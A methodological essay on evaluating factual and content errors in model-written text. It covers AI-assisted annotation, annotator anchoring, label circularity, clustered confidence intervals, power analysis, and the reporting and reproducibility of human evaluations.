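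Users can make the tool flag more words, but a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. In one test, a looser setting raised the tool's recall from about 40% to 60% and lowered the share of flagged words that were wrong from 95% to 40%. In texts with 100 wrong words, the strict setting would find 40 with about two false alarms, and the loose setting would find 60 with about 90.

### Long lists for experts to filter

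Many false alarms are acceptable if experts will review them. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, the researchers told GPT-4o to prioritize finding every possible error over avoiding false alarms, then judged its suggestions themselves. This second pass lengthened a human-made list of errors by almost a third. Two reviewers who judged the same suggestions agreed with a kappa of 0.73.

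Judging a specific suggestion is easier than searching an entire text, so it is a good use of an expert's time. But both reviewers worked from the same list of suggestions, so their agreement can't show how many errors the list left out.

The wording of a prompt can change how many errors an AI lists. In an example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one language error in a passage when the prompt didn't hint at a number. When the prompt suggested six, it listed exactly six, and five of those were trivial or not errors. This is a single case about grammar, but evaluators can easily avoid the risk by asking for every possible error without naming a number and allowing an empty list.

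### Correcting a model's marks

A model can also annotate the spans first. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with 50 crowdworkers selected from 230 by a qualification test. The texts were 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. The strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

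This does not make the model a safe replacement, because agreement was low. Depending on the subject, o3-mini's marks matched the crowdworkers' with an F1 of only 0.15 to 0.42. When the researchers examined samples of the marks, they accepted 49.5% of the models' and 45.3% of the crowdworkers'. The 49.5% isn't the models' overall precision, because half of their sample came from a separate task about propaganda, and rare categories had as many examples as common ones. Even when a model's mark was correct, people had often marked different words. Using both a model and crowdworkers, and checking every mark, would probably find more errors than using either alone.

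When a model marks errors first, human checkers may leave its wrong marks in place. *MQM Re-Annotation* tested this by adding false error marks to translations that professional translators were reviewing. On average, the translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones. One translator left 78.8% of them unchanged.

Most translators did keep searching. When they worked from scratch, they marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. When they started from a system's marks, they ended up with roughly 2.5 times as many as the system in one language pair and 2.8 times in the other. Their marks also agreed better with those that other translators had made and then reviewed, although agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Starting from the system's marks saved only 12% of their time in one language pair and 2% in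 the other.

### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A checking model may miss an error for the same reason the writing model made it. In the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, one model wrote both the summaries and the critiques. Their measurements also suggest that a model can sometimes recognise a flawed answer without producing a critique that explains the flaw. A short or empty list of critiques is therefore weak evidence that a summary is sound.

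AI checkers have particular trouble with details that are true but missing from the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* examined 150 errors that GPT-4o had missed, and 102 were of this kind. For example, a source might say that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, while the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false details, so it seems to have been checking the summary against what it had learned in training as well as against the source.

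Using a checker from a different developer may not solve this. For all four models in the study, each from a different developer, unsupported but true details were the most common kind of missed error. Priyanka and colleagues' AI judges had a similar weakness with plausible additions. An evaluator who cares about faithfulness should therefore have a person look for unsupported details without seeing the model's list.

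### Labels that flatter the model

Evaluators use human labels to test AI judges, but the test becomes partly circular if an AI helped make the labels. Averages from Si and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Workers' verdicts matched ChatGPT's on about 59% of the claims without help, about 72% with passages, and about 82% with ChatGPT's explanations. Testing ChatGPT against the last set of labels would show the highest agreement, although its accuracy was 78% throughout.

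Labels can favour a model if people saw its suggestions while labelling, even if they judged every suggestion correctly. Suppose some reports contain 100 errors, and people working alone find 50. Models A and B each find 60 with no false alarms, including 30 of the 50 that people found. People then see only A's list and correctly add its 30 new errors, which brings the labels to 80. If the models find errors independently, the labels will include about 18 of B's other 30 finds. A therefore scores 60 out of 80 and B about 48, although each found 60 of the 100 errors.

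| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 60% | 60% |
| Recall measured against the labels | 60 of 80 (75%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Precision measured against the labels | 60 of 60 (100%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

Two equally good judges now look quite different, because the evaluator counts 12 of judge B's correct finds as false alarms. Adding both judges' confirmed finds to the labels would bring the total to 92 and give each judge a recall of 65%. This would treat the judges equally but still overstate their recall, because the labels would not include the errors that nobody found.

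In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, GPT-4o suggested errors for the labels, was one of the models tested, and judged which of each model's answers matched the labels. These overlapping roles could have made its score somewhat too high, although its best F1 was 0.59, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.67, and people who checked the matching found it accurate. Evaluators can check for this effect by recording whether a person or a model first found each error and publishing a second set of scores that uses only the errors people found unaided.

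### An unaided first pass and a control group

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have people save their own marks before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their speakers, used this order. An expert later reviewed texts on which the people and the model had disagreed. The labels people applied were mostly correct, but they often missed about half of the labels they should have applied. The miss rate is high partly because the expert reviewed disputed texts, but it suggests that a model's list is most useful for catching what people overlook.

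Saving the unaided judgments also lets an evaluator count how often the AI's help makes them worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, a balance that would be better with a more accurate AI. In a search for content errors, annotators could be allowed to add marks freely after seeing the model's list but be required to give evidence from the source before deleting one of their own.

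People may search less carefully in the first pass if they know that help is coming. To detect this, an evaluator can randomly assign some texts to people who get no help at any stage. The comparison needs known errors, including planted ones, that the model misses as well as errors that it flags. Suppose there are 50 known errors and the model flags 30 of them:

| | Found among the 30 flagged errors | Found among the 20 missed errors | Total |
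|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 18 | 12 | 30 (60%) |
| People with help | 27 | 8 | 35 (70%) |

AI help raises recall by ten percentage points overall, but people find a third fewer of the errors that the model missed, which an evaluator would not see from the totals alone. It also makes sense to compare results with and without help again as annotators gain experience, since the help in Jain and colleagues' study stopped working once people had practised. Adding a few false suggestions to the model's list would identify annotators who accept almost everything.

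## Sample size, analysis and reporting

Suppose annotators check 30 claims in each of 100 reports and reject 150 of the 3,000, an error rate of 5%. If the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 4.2% to 5.8%. But claims in the same report share a source, a topic and usually an annotator. If the model misreads one table, several claims can be wrong as a result, so the interval should be wider.

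### Many claims from few documents

The within-document correlation measures how alike the claims in a document are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different documents, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. It determines how many independent claims the sample is worth:

effective claims = total claims / (1 + (claims per document − 1) × within-document correlation)

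With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 claims are equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 770, independent claims, and the confidence interval widens to 3.5–6.5%. The table shows other ways to collect the claims, assuming the same correlation.

| Documents | Claims checked in each | Total claims | Effective claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 770 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 870 |
| 200 | 15 | 3,000 | 1,250 |
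| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,580 |

Doubling the claims per document adds only about 100 effective claims, and 100 documents can never provide more than 1,000 effective claims. Spreading the original number of verdicts over 300 documents doubles the effective number of claims, but annotators then have to read 300 sources.

The correlation can be much more damaging than in this example. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) when data are grouped. On DROP, an automatic reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The questions therefore gave only about as much precision as a thousand independent ones.

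Another method is to draw whole documents at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the error rate thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small, so correct error bars would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

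Judgments by the same annotator are also correlated. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) used real summary ratings to estimate how much ratings vary between annotators and between documents, then simulated evaluations of equally good systems. Standard tests that ignored which annotator and document each rating came from found a false difference up to about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The error rate was higher with few annotators. The paper recommends mixed-effects models, which account for differences in annotators' strictness and documents' difficulty.

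### When annotators find no errors

If annotators check 300 independent claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. With an error rate of p, the chance that n claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

upper limit at 95% confidence ≈ 3 / n

A 1% error rate may sound negligible, but about a quarter of reports with 30 independent claims would contain at least one error.

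If annotators had found no errors in the 3,000 claims above, the limit would be 3/770, or 0.39%, instead of 0.1%. But the 0.1 correlation would be a guess, because a sample without errors can't show how strongly errors cluster. Counting documents instead of claims is safer. If none of 100 reports contains an error, up to about 3% of all such reports may contain one.

These limits also assume that annotators find every error. If their recall is 70%, the evaluator should divide the limit by 0.7, which raises 0.39% to 0.56%.

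### Comparing two systems on the same sources

Some documents are harder to summarise than others, so it helps to give both systems the same ones. Suppose two systems each summarise five council notices:

| Notice | Errors by system A | Errors by system B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

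If the evaluator treats these as two unrelated sets of summaries, the difference of 1.2 has a standard error of about 2.0 and could easily be chance. But system B made more errors on every notice. Calculating the standard error from the five differences gives 0.2, which makes chance a poor explanation. Miller gives the general formula:

SE² of the difference = SE² of A + SE² of B − 2 × correlation × SE of A × SE of B

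If the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing improves precision as much as doubling the number of documents. Analyzing one score difference per document also accounts for the clustering of claims within documents. The same annotator should judge both outputs, so that the annotator's strictness or leniency affects both equally.

Testing many pairs of systems also raises the risk of false positives. Five systems make ten pairs, and each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every pair, including pairs a user might have left out of the report.

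### Choosing the sample size beforehand

A power analysis calculates how large a sample needs to be to have a good chance of detecting a difference that matters. For an 80% chance, with the usual 5% risk of a false finding, the formula for paired documents is:

documents needed = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest difference that matters)²

Suppose a pilot study finds that the difference in errors per report has a standard deviation of 3. Detecting an average difference of one error per report takes 71 documents, and detecting a difference of half an error takes 283. In an example by Miller, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 independent questions. A small pilot can underestimate the standard deviation, so it is sensible to plan for more documents than the formula gives.

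Most human evaluations are smaller than this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers that used Likert ratings, and 69% of the comparisons used 100 texts or fewer. Its simulations suggest that three workers rating 100 texts would reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale, if ratings vary as much as they did in most of its datasets. When a small study does find a significant difference, it tends to overestimate its size. Differences between better models are even harder to detect because their outputs differ less often and more subtly, as *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) points out.

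*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends more workers per text, while Steen and Markert found that, when comparing systems on a fixed budget, it is better to collect one judgment on each of many summaries than several on each of fewer. These recommendations are compatible because adding workers to the same texts increases the budget. But both studies concern ratings, and a second reader is more valuable when looking for content errors because they can find errors the first reader missed. A reasonable compromise is to have one reader check most documents and two check a random subset, to estimate how many errors single readers miss.

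### Settling disagreements

When the source can settle a disagreement, annotators should go back to it together, as in a calibration round. The procedure in *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suits such cases. Two people labelled each item separately and discussed their differences, and a third decided any that remained. This is expensive, as labelling 72 annotation tasks described in 41 papers took staff time worth about €6,300.

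Majority voting is cheaper and works when most annotators get most items right, but it works badly for errors that are hard to notice. The table shows what happens to a real error when three annotators search independently.

| Chance that each annotator finds the error | Chance that a majority marks it | Chance that at least one marks it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% |
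| 10% | 3% | 27% |

If each of three annotators has a 30% chance of finding an error, a majority vote is less likely to keep it than a single annotator is to find it. Voting counts annotators who overlooked the error as if they had checked the words and approved them, so marks made by only one person need a review rather than a vote, as with the basketball reports.

Evaluators should report some disagreements instead of resolving them. Two clinicians may agree that a summary omits a drug's mild side effect but disagree about whether that matters. Forcing them to agree would hide this from the reader. The evaluator can publish the individual judgments and report how many annotators thought the omission was serious, with their reasons. But if the disagreement comes from unclear instructions, the evaluator should fix the instructions and have the annotators judge those items again.

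### What published evaluations leave out

Readers often can't tell whether an evaluation followed any of this advice. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate long or open-ended text from models, all from language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They checked each paper for 20 items of information that would help others understand or repeat the evaluation. They expected most papers to report 15 or 16, but the median was 7, and only five papers reported more than 13.

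| Information | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that annotators judged | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions for annotators | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Method of settling disagreements | about 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9–10% |
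| Filtering of poor data | 6% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

Papers that reported how many annotators and texts they used typically had three annotators, and the median number of texts was 170. Among papers that explained how they settled disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the judgments and 17% reached a consensus.

Mei and colleagues recorded only whether a paper reported each item. A paper with vague instructions or a tiny sample still got credit, so the evaluations could be worse than the counts suggest. The counts could also understate quality, because some researchers may have filtered their data without mentioning it, and not every item applies to every study. The percentages are approximate, since the three assistants who helped read the papers matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions in a test set of five papers (kappa 0.51).

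Mei and colleagues used AI to label a larger set of papers and found that people and AI judges rated the same qualities in 4% of the relevant papers at the EMNLP conference in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Human evaluation is thus used to test AI judges more often than in 2023. In the papers they read by hand, they saw no obvious improvement in reporting when human judgments were used for this.

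Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022. Only 18.7% of the descriptions covered annotator training. Papers that used annotation to evaluate models reported less than papers that used it to build datasets, even though their main conclusions often depended on the annotation.

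### Repeating earlier evaluations

Missing details make it hard to repeat an evaluation. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for human evaluations that other laboratories could repeat. They excluded 61 of 177 papers as unsuitable, for example because a repeat would cost too much. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 had enough public information for a repeat. The researchers wrote to each paper's authors, but only 39% replied, and many of those no longer had the files. They obtained full details for experiments from 15 papers. They chose six experiments to repeat and then found flaws in five, so they decided to standardise and correct evaluations before having two laboratories run each one.

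Later repeats had mixed results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes one that is especially relevant to content errors. Two annotators, who could use the internet, decided whether machine-written definitions of scientific terms contained factual errors. Two other annotators later repeated the task. The table shows the share of definitions counted as wrong under two rules.

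| System | Both annotators must see an error: original | Same rule: repeat | One annotator is enough: original | Same rule: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

The original evaluation found large differences between the systems, and the repeat found almost none. AI judges ranked the systems in the same order as the original annotators, which makes the original ranking more plausible but doesn't prove it. Error rates also depend on how many annotators must object before an error is counted. In the original study, SVM's error rate was 38% if one annotator's objection was enough and 16% if it wasn't.

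Other results held up well when studies were repeated. In one study, people chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original text. Two repeats, each with 120 evaluators, ranked every pair of systems in the same order as the first study. Across the repeats from 2023 to 2025, studies with more evaluators tended to have more stable results, but they often had simpler tasks too, so the number of evaluators may not be the reason.

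The two least stable results came from counting contradicted facts and counting redundancies. In the study of contradicted facts, counts of supported facts were much more stable. This may be because stability is measured relative to the size of the count, so a small change in a low count looks large. When Thomson and Reiter's team marked new basketball reports, the average number of errors barely changed but the ranking of the systems did.

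*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) provides a standard form for recording the details of a human evaluation. It covers the published sources, the systems, the sample and annotators, the qualities judged, and ethics. It has separate questions about statistical power, whether annotators were experts or the paper's own authors, how the researchers checked quality, and how far annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier judgments. Ideally, researchers complete the form before collecting data, which makes later changes to the design easier to see. Belz and Thomson acknowledge that this takes time, especially at first. Completing the form doesn't guarantee a good evaluation, but it helps readers see what is wrong with a poor one.

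### Questions to ask of a published evaluation

- What counted as an error, and what did annotators check the text against?
- Did annotators have the source, enough paid time to read it, and a reason to do so?
- Who were the annotators, and what test of finding errors did they pass?
- What share of known errors did they find, including omissions and plausible additions?
- How many documents and annotators were there, as well as how many claims?
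- Did the systems work from the same sources, and does the confidence interval allow for related judgments?
- What happened to errors that only one annotator marked?
- Did annotators see AI suggestions before making their own judgments?
- Are the instructions, outputs and individual judgments available to check?
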